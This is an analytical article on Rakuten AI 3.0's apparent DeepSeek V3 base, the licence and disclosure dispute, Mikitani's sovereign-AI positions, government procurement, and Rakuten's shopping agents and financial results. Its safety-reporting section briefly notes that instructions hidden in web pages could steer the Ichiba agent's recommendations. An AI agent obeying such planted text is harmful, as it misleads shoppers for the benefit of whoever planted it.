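Rakuten published the model on Hugging Face on 17 March 2026. A published model comes with a small configuration file that specifies how to arrange its parameters, which are stored as long lists of numbers. Developers who opened Rakuten's file found the label "deepseek_v3". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024.

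Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the label soon after the release and noted that the parameter count and the 128,000-token limit on text also matched V3. King of Computer Media added that both models had 61 layers and the same internal width of 7,168 numbers. The label also appears on *RakutenAI-3.0-AWQ*, a compressed copy of Rakuten's model that a developer published under the name aixsatoshi. Rakuten's description in December had already matched DeepSeek's design, including three layers without separate experts.

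The label identifies the model's design but not where its weights came from. Rakuten could have taken DeepSeek's published design and trained a new model from scratch, and it might have had enough time to do so. The original V3 took about 2.8 million hours of graphics-card time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025), and 2,000 cards could do that much work in about two months. Bloomberg reported that Rakuten had "thousands" of Nvidia chips.

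But Rakuten's wording makes this unlikely. In December it said it had developed Rakuten AI 3.0 by "leveraging the best models from the open source community" and adding its own data, engineering and research. In March it dropped the word "models" and wrote "the best from the open source community". It named no base model either time, although it had credited Mistral for Rakuten AI 7B. In July 2026 the Hugging Face page for Rakuten AI 3.0 still did not mention DeepSeek.

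### The licence

Rakuten's obligations to DeepSeek depend on which version of V3 it used. DeepSeek released the original parameters under its own licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0* classes as "source-available" rather than open source. Anyone who distributes an adapted model under that licence must pass on its restrictions, including a ban on military use. In March 2025 DeepSeek released an improved V3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It requires only that copies include the original copyright notice and permission text, as ConductAtlas' *Attribution and Notice Requirement* explains for a related DeepSeek model.

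Rakuten has not said which version it used, and the configuration file doesn't identify it because both versions have the same design. The later version is the more natural choice, since it was better and had been available for months when Rakuten's project began. If Rakuten used the later version, it could release the result under the Apache 2.0 licence as long as it kept DeepSeek's notice with the files. If Rakuten started from the original, Apache 2.0 was the wrong licence, because it contains none of the restrictions that DeepSeek required others to pass on.

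According to King of Computer Media, Rakuten first replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with its own Apache licence, then added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after complaints. The site is small and openly hostile to Rakuten, so its account deserves some caution. If the account is accurate, the first upload broke the one condition of the MIT licence, and Rakuten could correct this by restoring the full licence notice. The NOTICE file would also be the best evidence that Rakuten had adapted DeepSeek's work. Hugging Face's *Rakuten* page recorded a further update to the model around 1 April without describing the change.

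King of Computer Media also reported that Rakuten had not commented publicly on the dispute. The economy ministry is not known to have commented either. In December Takuya Watanabe, who runs the ministry's AI industry office, had welcomed "the successful development of large scale, efficient AI models".

### Was the criticism fair?

Adapting an open model is normal practice in Japan. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI*, describes companies and research institutions that build on models from Nvidia, the American chip maker. Several of the rivals in Rakuten's December comparison were also adaptations, and their names included the name of the base model. The Japanese developer ABEJA, for example, openly used a Chinese base, naming its model ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese after Alibaba's Qwen models.

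The critics had a better case on disclosure. Isono and Kumagai (2026), in *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み*, a policy brief from the Institute of Developing Economies in Japan, cite press reports that Rakuten may have used a Chinese model. They write that the careless use of the term "domestic AI" damaged trust in the whole industry. They recommend that Japan not ban Chinese AI, but they argue that users need to know what they are using to judge its risks.

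Rakuten called the model "Japan's largest high-performance AI model" in its English announcements. If Rakuten built it on DeepSeek V3, the size was DeepSeek's achievement, and any Japanese company that adapted the same model could have made the same claim.

Some Japanese users were angry that a company had spent public money on adapting a Chinese model. Their anger is understandable, but adaptation may be a sensible use of a subsidy. Training a model of this size from scratch costs far more, and the result might well be worse. Taxpayers need to know how much Rakuten improved the model. Comparing Rakuten AI 3.0 with the unmodified DeepSeek V3 on the same Japanese tests would show this, but Rakuten left DeepSeek out of its December table. Without that comparison, the high scores could be mostly DeepSeek's work or owe a lot to Rakuten's Japanese data.

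Security concerns about DeepSeek are separate from the question of credit. The Japanese government had warned ministries about the risks of using DeepSeek, and the country's privacy regulator had pointed out that DeepSeek stores personal data on servers in China. That warning applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service. Rakuten says it runs Rakuten AI 3.0 in its own isolated cloud and keeps all data there, so using the model sends nothing to China. The original training could still influence the model, however. Isono and Kumagai write that Chinese models have political censorship built in, while American ones carry a Western view of history. Further training may weaken such biases without removing them, so a school or ministry has a practical reason to ask about the base model.

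Rakuten also said it wanted the open release to speed up AI development in Japan. Hugging Face showed about 26,900 downloads in the month before 30 April, but by July the monthly count was only 81. These counts are crude, since automated systems may download a model repeatedly, while a company that keeps a copy needs to download it only once. Still, they give little sign of lasting interest among outside developers.

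### Mikitani's statements on sovereign AI

Mikitani and JANE made several statements about dependence on foreign technology before and after the dispute.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | JANE, policy slides | Japan is on course to become a "colony" of the largest cloud companies |
| November 2025 | JANE, comment to the government | Japan should adapt existing AI, but relying on foreign core technology is a risk |
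| December 2025 | Mikitani, paper for the Digital Society Initiative Conference | The government should actively support sovereign AI |
| January 2026 | Mikitani, Project Syndicate essay | Japan should avoid "counterproductive notions of 'digital sovereignty'" and work with foreign AI companies |
| May 2026 | Mikitani, paper for the same conference | Subsidies and government purchases should include domestic AI built on global open models |

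In the February slides, JANE supported the colony warning with trade figures. Japan's deficit in digital services had grown from 2.1 trillion yen in 2014 to 6.7 trillion in 2024. JANE blamed taxes and regulations that had not kept up with the digital economy, and proposed cutting both. By November it had turned to AI agents, fearing that people would soon learn about products mainly through agents that run on foreign technology. It called this a threat to Japan's "cultural sovereignty" as well as its industry. But it thought competing in every area of basic AI technology was unrealistic. It wanted Japan to adapt existing models and invest where its industry was already strong, for instance in robotics and medical devices.

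In his May 2026 paper, Mikitani writes that domestic AI protects economic security and "data sovereignty" and keeps Japan from becoming an "AI colony", but that a country which insists on making everything itself will fall behind. He proposes building domestic AI on the best open models from around the world. He asks that subsidies "continue" to cover such models, so in his view they already qualify. The Japan Association of New Economy's *Comment* (2026), an English summary of the paper, includes the general idea but omits the subsidy request.

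The combination makes sense up to a point. Unlike a company that rents a model over the internet, one that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, keep its data there, and go on using the model if the developer goes bankrupt or falls out with the Japanese government. But downloading a model does not give anyone the ability to build the next one. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, Rakuten could keep the version it has, but that version would soon be out of date because models improve fast, as Mikitani himself stresses.

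His January essay is harder to reconcile with his other statements. He recommends working with frontier companies "from the US and elsewhere", and the leading American ones mostly rent out closed models that run in large data centres. This is close to the dependence that JANE had warned about eleven months earlier. He may have meant only that Japan should not shut out foreign technology, which would still allow it to build its own. But he did not define "digital sovereignty" in January or "sovereign AI" in December, and in May he used "data sovereignty" approvingly. He also wrote the January essay for international readers, and the other two papers for a Japanese government council that discusses what the state should support.

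All these positions suit Rakuten, which buys models from American companies and builds on open ones with a Japanese subsidy. Keitai Watch's *楽天モバイル、法人向け「Rakuten AI for Business」にClaude活用の分析機能などを追加* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Rakuten Mobile added research and data-analysis functions to Rakuten AI for Business that run on Claude, a model from the American developer Anthropic. JANE had made the argument for adaptation in November, four months before the dispute, so Mikitani did not invent it to answer his critics. But Rakuten had been working on its GENIAC project since the summer, so the argument already served the company's interests when JANE made it.

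In the May paper, Mikitani supported domestic AI built on foreign open models only on the condition that it raised no economic security or cybersecurity problems. He did not say who should decide this or how, and he did not mention China or DeepSeek. The condition matters most when the base model is Chinese, and a ministry could hardly apply it if the developer had not named the base.

### The government's choice of domestic models

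Mikitani also asked the government to review annually the models it uses in Genai, the Digital Agency's AI system for civil servants, and to invite new applicants each time. In December 2025 the agency invited Japanese companies to offer their models for a trial. It announced the results on 6 March 2026, and Rakuten was not among the winners.

The seven successful companies were Customer Cloud, NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, and KDDI with its partner ELYZA, according to Customer Cloud's announcement (2026). The agency had received 15 applications, according to a summary of the Digital Agency's *松本大臣記者会見(令和8年3月6日)* (2026), a press conference by the digital minister. Whether Rakuten applied is not public, but it could have, since it unveiled its model while applications were open. The agency made its choice eleven days before Rakuten published the model, so the dispute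 over DeepSeek cannot explain Rakuten's absence from the list.

The Digital Agency set out its rules in *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). Applicants had to provide their models free for the first year and run them on the government's cloud. They also had to answer 50 questions they had not seen before, while officials watched online. One sample question tests whether the model will invent the main points of a nonexistent 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty".

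Models built on foreign ones were not ruled out. The entry from KDDI and ELYZA was openly built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. By May, however, the Digital Agency (2026) listed contracts with only five companies, none of them for this model or Customer Cloud's. The agency gave no reason. Fujitsu, which developed its Takane models with the Canadian company Cohere, was still on the list, so there is no sign that the agency had decided to accept only models built entirely in Japan.

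Mikitani's request for regular selection rounds is reasonable, since a model chosen in 2026 may be far behind a year later. The agency had already planned further calls from fiscal 2027, so the request was less of a change than it might seem. Mikitani wanted the calls every year, along with a review of the models already in use. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of three of the agency's first choices between September and November 2026, in which civil servants compare answers and pick the better one without knowing which model wrote it. The comparison includes foreign models, since the chat function ran on Claude and an Amazon model in May. The agency will use the results to decide what to buy the following year.

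A new round would give Rakuten a chance to enter, but it would have to be more open than it was in March. On its application form, the agency asks whether the developer built the model from scratch or used another one, and how the developer made sure that the training data contained no pirated works. A company that adapts DeepSeek V3 can easily answer the first question but would find the second much harder, because only DeepSeek knows exactly what it used to train the original. Sekiguchi (2026) reports in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* that a model's development history and the legality of its training data are now part of the procurement process.

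## AI agents, business results and safety measures at Rakuten, 2025 to 2026

Rakuten uses AI mainly in its own services, and in 2025 it began to move from chatbots to agents. At the company's annual business conference that July, Mikitani said AI was turning from a "super search engine" into an assistant that acts for its user. *Mickey Mikitani*, Rakuten's account of the speech, includes his examples of booking a trip and arranging the train home. Rakuten launched an agent called Rakuten AI at the event and built it into Rakuten Link, the app its mobile customers use.

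A year later, Rakuten (2026) reported with its second-quarter results that it had agents in 17 services, was preparing seven more and planned to reach over 50 in the near future. Ting Cai, the AI chief, said he wanted to reach people earlier in the buying process. Rakuten also has a defensive reason to build agents, because if shoppers start by asking ChatGPT what to buy, OpenAI's system determines which shops they see. JANE had expressed the same fear about foreign agents in November 2025.

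### One shopping request, step by step

Rakuten added an agent to the Rakuten Ichiba app in January 2026. Suppose a shopper wants a waterproof jacket for a hike in June and can spend 15,000 yen. From the description by Rakuten (2026), the request would go roughly like this:

1. The shopper taps an icon on the app's home screen and types or speaks the request, or adds a photo of a similar jacket.
2. The agent asks about whatever is still unclear, such as the size.
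3. It looks through product details and price comparisons from a catalogue of about 500 million items.
4. It adds results from a general web search, for instance on the June climate or on current fashions.
5. It recommends jackets, and the shopper decides whether to buy one.

None of these steps needs the shopper's purchase history, so a competitor with a large catalogue could have built much the same agent. Rakuten wrote that it aimed to use its marketing data "going forward", which means the agent started without the records Mikitani had called Rakuten's great advantage.

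The announcement also describes an agent that recommends products rather than buying them. That month Mikitani told merchants that AI "can actually complete transactions for you", according to Rakuten's *A flywheel of shopping, mobile, and AI* (2026). He was talking about Rakuten's agents in general, some of which may have been more advanced than the one on Ichiba.

The "Super Agent" that Mikitani presented in August 2026 relied much more on personal data and is supposed to work across all of Rakuten's services. In Rakuten's *Dawn of the Super Agent* (2026), an employee, Yupeng Zhang, asked it to plan a family trip to Okinawa. Based on his past behaviour, it favoured accommodation with a kitchen and added sunscreen to the order, because he had been sunburnt on holiday the year before. When he asked for a more relaxed pace, it blocked out the dates in his calendar and drafted an email to his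 wife. It also suggested ways to earn more Rakuten Points.

This is a better example of the argument from data, since a general chatbot would not know about the kitchen or the sunburn unless Zhang told it. But a rehearsed demonstration by an employee is weak evidence of how often the agent is right. Some customers will also not want a shop to remember health information, even something as minor as a sunburn.

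Mikitani called the Super Agent a "personal executive assistant". An assistant normally works for one person, but Rakuten also earns money from the merchants and hotels the agent chooses between, including by selling them advertising. Rakuten's *FY2026 Q1 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026) records a press session in May 2026 in which a Rakuten speaker went straight from describing AI advice on golf clubs to the growth of advertising revenue. In its January announcement, Rakuten did not say whether merchants could pay for a better place in the agent's recommendations.

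### What Mikitani wants to leave to people

Mikitani has long argued that online shopping should not feel like using a vending machine. In July 2025 he called AI "a tool, not a replacement" and said that a luxury handbag made entirely by robots would never mean as much as an artisan's. In January 2026 he told merchants that AI should complement what they do "and sometimes substitute for it". In August he demonstrated an AI store manager, provisionally named Ichiko, that would answer a shop's customers at any hour.

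A merchant gives the store manager a personality and detailed knowledge of the products. The system also uses what Rakuten knows about the shopper, so a beginner and an experienced golfer would get different advice on clubs. Mikitani said a real person was still best but could not handle tens of thousands of requests around the clock. That is a fair point for a shop with two employees, but a customer who chats with an imitation of the shopkeeper may believe the shopkeeper is replying. In January 2025, JANE suggested a rule that AI services should identify themselves, which would suit Ichiko well.

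Mikitani's examples are mostly about warmth and character. When an agent can spend money, it matters less whether it sounds human than which decisions a person must make, such as approving a payment or promising a refund. He did not specify those decisions in these speeches, and he described the Super Agent as handling everything up to "payment completion".

AI avatars of Mikitani and other executives presented the company's results on 13 November 2025, according to Rakuten's *Quarterly profitability, record-high EBITDA* (2025). Rakuten's *Mikitani to engineers* (2025) reports that two days later he told engineers that employees who could not use AI would find it "difficult to thrive", and announced a chief AI officer for every business unit.

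Rakuten was inconsistent about whether its AI store manager had launched. In an August 2026 post on the second-quarter results, Mikitani wrote in the present tense of "deploying AI shop managers". In another post on the results, Rakuten wrote that the store manager was coming "later this year" and that users would see the Super Agent "soon".

### Results for individual tools

At a press briefing on 7 July 2026, Rakuten presented its shopping agent and a set of AI tools for merchants. The time needed to handle enquiries had fallen to a third, according to Keitai Watch's *「楽天市場」の接客が激変、楽天AI導入で問い合わせ対応時間が3分の1になった理由* (2026). The benefit to a merchant depends on how much staff time goes to enquiries. If they take up a quarter of working hours, the change frees a sixth of all hours. Doing the same work in the remaining five-sixths is a 20% gain in output per hour, which would meet the Triple 20 target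 for clients. If enquiries take up only 5% of hours, the gain is about 3.4%. A shorter handling time also doesn't show that customers got the right answer.

Mikitani said in his November 2025 talk that AI had raised efficiency at Rakuten Pet Insurance by 28% and that Rakuten Mobile had cut its electricity use by 20%. Both figures reach the 20% target in Triple 20, but that target covered Rakuten's operations as a whole. The first figure comes from a small insurer and the second concerns a single cost, so neither shows whether Rakuten met the target overall.

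In August 2026, Rakuten reported that AI had cut the time to a purchase on Ichiba by 41% and raised the average order by 17%. Rakuten did not describe how it made the comparison, and people who use a shopping agent may differ from those who don't, for example because they are looking for something expensive. Larger orders benefit Rakuten and the merchant, but shoppers may have spent more than they planned.

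*AI経由の流通総額163倍、コスト35億円削減* (鳥栖, 2026) reported in November that sales through an AI product-discovery feed in the Ichiba app had grown 163-fold in about nine months. That multiple mostly reflects a tiny starting point. If the feed had sold 10 million yen of goods in its first month, it would now sell 1.63 billion yen a month, or about 0.3% of monthly sales on a mall with annual sales of 6 trillion yen. Some of those shoppers would have found the same goods by ordinary search. The article's other figure, a saving of 3.5 billion yen from an AI customer-service system called Raptor, is more useful because it is an amount of money.

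In August, Mikitani repeated that AI as a whole had contributed about 25.5 billion yen to profit in 2025. Rakuten (2026) reported group operating income of only 14.4 billion yen for that year under international accounting standards. If the two figures are comparable, Rakuten would have made an operating loss of 11.1 billion yen without AI. But Mikitani did not explain how Rakuten calculated the contribution or whether it had subtracted the cost of AI. Bloomberg put Cai's team at 1,000 people, whose pay alone would come to 10 billion yen at an assumed 10 million yen each.

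By Rakuten's own adjusted measure, operating income rose by 99.2 billion yen in 2025 to 106.3 billion. In the *Q4 2025 Rakuten Group Inc Earnings Call*, the company attributed the rise to finance and to smaller losses in mobile. AI may have helped both, but Rakuten didn't attribute the rise to it. The group still made a net loss of 177.8 billion yen, its seventh in a row, according to Jiji Press's *Rakuten Group Posts Net Loss of 177.8 B. Yen* (2026).

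### The profit of the second quarter of 2026

When Rakuten announced its first quarterly net profit in six years, MediaPost's *Rakuten Sees Earnings Growth From AI* (2026) reported that the company "attributed the growth to advertising and artificial intelligence". Rakuten's release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Rakuten Group Q2 FY2026 financial results highlights* (2026), credits growth in Internet Services and FinTech and smaller losses in mobile. The release mentions AI as a cause of growth only for advertising. The adjusted operating results of the three divisions show where the improvement came from. The 2025 figures are calculated from the changes Rakuten reported.

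| Division, billion yen | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Services | 13.7 | 23.1 | +9.4 |
| FinTech | 43.2 | 69.2 | +26.0 |
| Mobile | −37.2 | −33.1 | +4.1 |

FinTech accounts for about two-thirds of the divisions' combined improvement of 39.5 billion yen. The group total rose by only about 22 billion yen after adjustments between divisions. Higher Bank of Japan interest rates helped Rakuten Bank, which held 13.3 trillion yen of deposits. A quarter of a percentage point on that sum is worth about 8 billion yen a quarter, before any increase in the interest paid to depositors. The brokerage benefited from busy markets, and the card business gained members and higher spending per member.

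Advertising revenue rose by 15.6% to 65.6 billion yen, an increase of nearly 9 billion. Even if AI had produced all of that increase at no cost, advertising would explain less than a quarter of the improvement across the divisions. Some of the advertising revenue also came from other Rakuten companies. AI may also have cut costs elsewhere, but the release gives no figure for this.

Rakuten's net profit of 27.2 billion yen exceeded its operating income of 20.0 billion, so financial items and tax together must have added 7.2 billion. Of the net profit, 7.7 billion belonged to Rakuten's own shareholders and the rest to outside investors in its subsidiaries. The Next Web's *Rakuten turns its first profit in six years* likewise credits e-commerce and finance, and warns that the group still carries heavy debt from building the mobile network.

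After this profit, Rakuten lost 62.7 billion yen in the third quarter, according to *Rakuten loses 62.7bn yen in Q3 even as ad sales climb 11%* (Rijo, 2026). The main causes were losses on currency swaps and a tax bill of 48.8 billion yen, nearly half of it from reorganising the finance businesses. AI explains this loss no better than it explains the earlier profit. The group's adjusted operating income was the highest in any quarter since Rakuten launched its mobile network.

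However, Internet Services, the division where AI should help sales most, did badly. Its adjusted profit fell by 31% and its revenue by 0.7%, while advertising growth slowed to 11.1%. Rakuten also reported that AI search had raised the conversion rate on Ichiba by 32.3% in a test. That gain had yet to show in the division's results, perhaps because the test covered few searches or because other businesses in the division did worse. *楽天、三木谷社長など登壇のテクノロジーイベント「Rakuten AI Technology Conference 2026」を11/14にクリムゾンハウスで開催* (大嶋, 2026) lists Mikitani on the programme for Rakuten's AI technology conference, scheduled for the day after the announcement.

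### Which models Rakuten uses, and the reasoning on cost

Bloomberg described Cai's task as building AI that can support commercial transactions at minimal cost. A shop earns a little on each sale, but it pays for every conversation with a shopping agent, including those that end without a purchase. Mikitani told the engineers in November 2025 that the number of tokens Rakuten used internally had grown 17-fold in a year. With that growth, the price per token would have to fall by 94% to keep the bill constant.

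Mikitani made a similar argument to merchants. A general-purpose AI is "great as a dictionary", he said, but AI for shopping needs tuning, and outsourcing all of it would make no economic sense. Rakuten still uses some models from other companies. In August 2026 Taku Okoshi, the executive in charge of AI services, said that Rakuten AI 3.0 handled about 19% of the tokens used inside the company. He planned to use it in Ichiba and Rakuten Travel as well.

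Rakuten AI 3.0 handled 19% of the tokens, which limits how much it can have saved so far. If every token would otherwise cost the same, and the model achieves the full 90% saving Rakuten claims, moving those tokens to it cuts the total bill by about 17%. The other 81% went to other models, some of which may be Rakuten's own smaller ones.

Anthropic's Claude, one of the outside models, runs part of Rakuten AI for Business and helps Rakuten's engineers with programming. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it cited a test at Rakuten in which the model had reworked open-source code on its own for seven hours. OpenAI's role is less clear. Mikitani still cited the partnership with OpenAI in his January 2026 essay, but Rakuten's accounts of his January and August speeches do not mention it. Rakuten has not announced an end to the agreements.

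Rakuten also became slightly more open about where its own models come from. In its account of the August keynote, it acknowledges that Rakuten AI 3.0, like the 7B and 2.0 models, builds on open models, though it still does not name DeepSeek. At the same event, Okoshi said he believed Rakuten was the only company in Japan developing a model of about 700 billion parameters. Mikitani put Japan "about 3, 4, or 5 laps behind".

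Another demonstration may show the missing part of Rakuten's GENIAC project, the promised model with a much larger memory. Yu Hirate, a Rakuten researcher, gave a model still in development 18 years of his own purchases and asked how his habits had changed. It identified a brand he had started buying from repeatedly around 2021, when he was working from home. Rakuten said the new design could use such long histories without prohibitive computing costs. If that proves true in a product, it would support the argument from data better than the January shopping agent does.

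### Safety reporting

Mikitani's case for voluntary rules depends on companies being open about how they manage risks. The Hiroshima AI Process, which he praised in his January essay, includes a questionnaire for AI developers, and the OECD publishes their answers. Rakuten has taken part since the first reports came out in April 2025.

In its answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, Rakuten says that it analyses its systems for bias. It also says that its intellectual property, privacy and legal compliance departments, along with a privacy specialist, must review any system before the group releases it as a provider. These controls are sensible, and reviewing before release matters because an open-weight model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it. But Rakuten describes each review in a single sentence, without explaining how reviewers decide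 or whether they have ever stopped a release.

King of Computer Media reported that DeepSeek's licence notice was missing at first from Rakuten AI 3.0. Outsiders noticed because they could open the model's files. If the report is right, either Rakuten's intellectual property reviewers overlooked a basic condition of the licence or their review did not cover it.

Outsiders cannot inspect Rakuten's agents directly. A customer can try out requests and complain about bad advice, but cannot see which personal data the agent used or why it preferred one merchant. Review before release also reveals less about an agent than about a model. The Ichiba agent, for example, reads web pages that change every day, and somebody could hide instructions in a page to steer the agent's recommendations. To judge that risk, an outsider would need to know how Rakuten monitors the agent after release and how often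 the agent makes mistakes.

On privacy, Rakuten's answer links to its binding corporate rules, which are internal rules for moving personal data between a group's companies. Under EU law, a European regulator has to approve them. The rules don't show that a shopping agent in Japan keeps users' data private, but they have the strongest outside check of anything in the answer. That check comes from the kind of binding regulation that Mikitani wants Japan to avoid.
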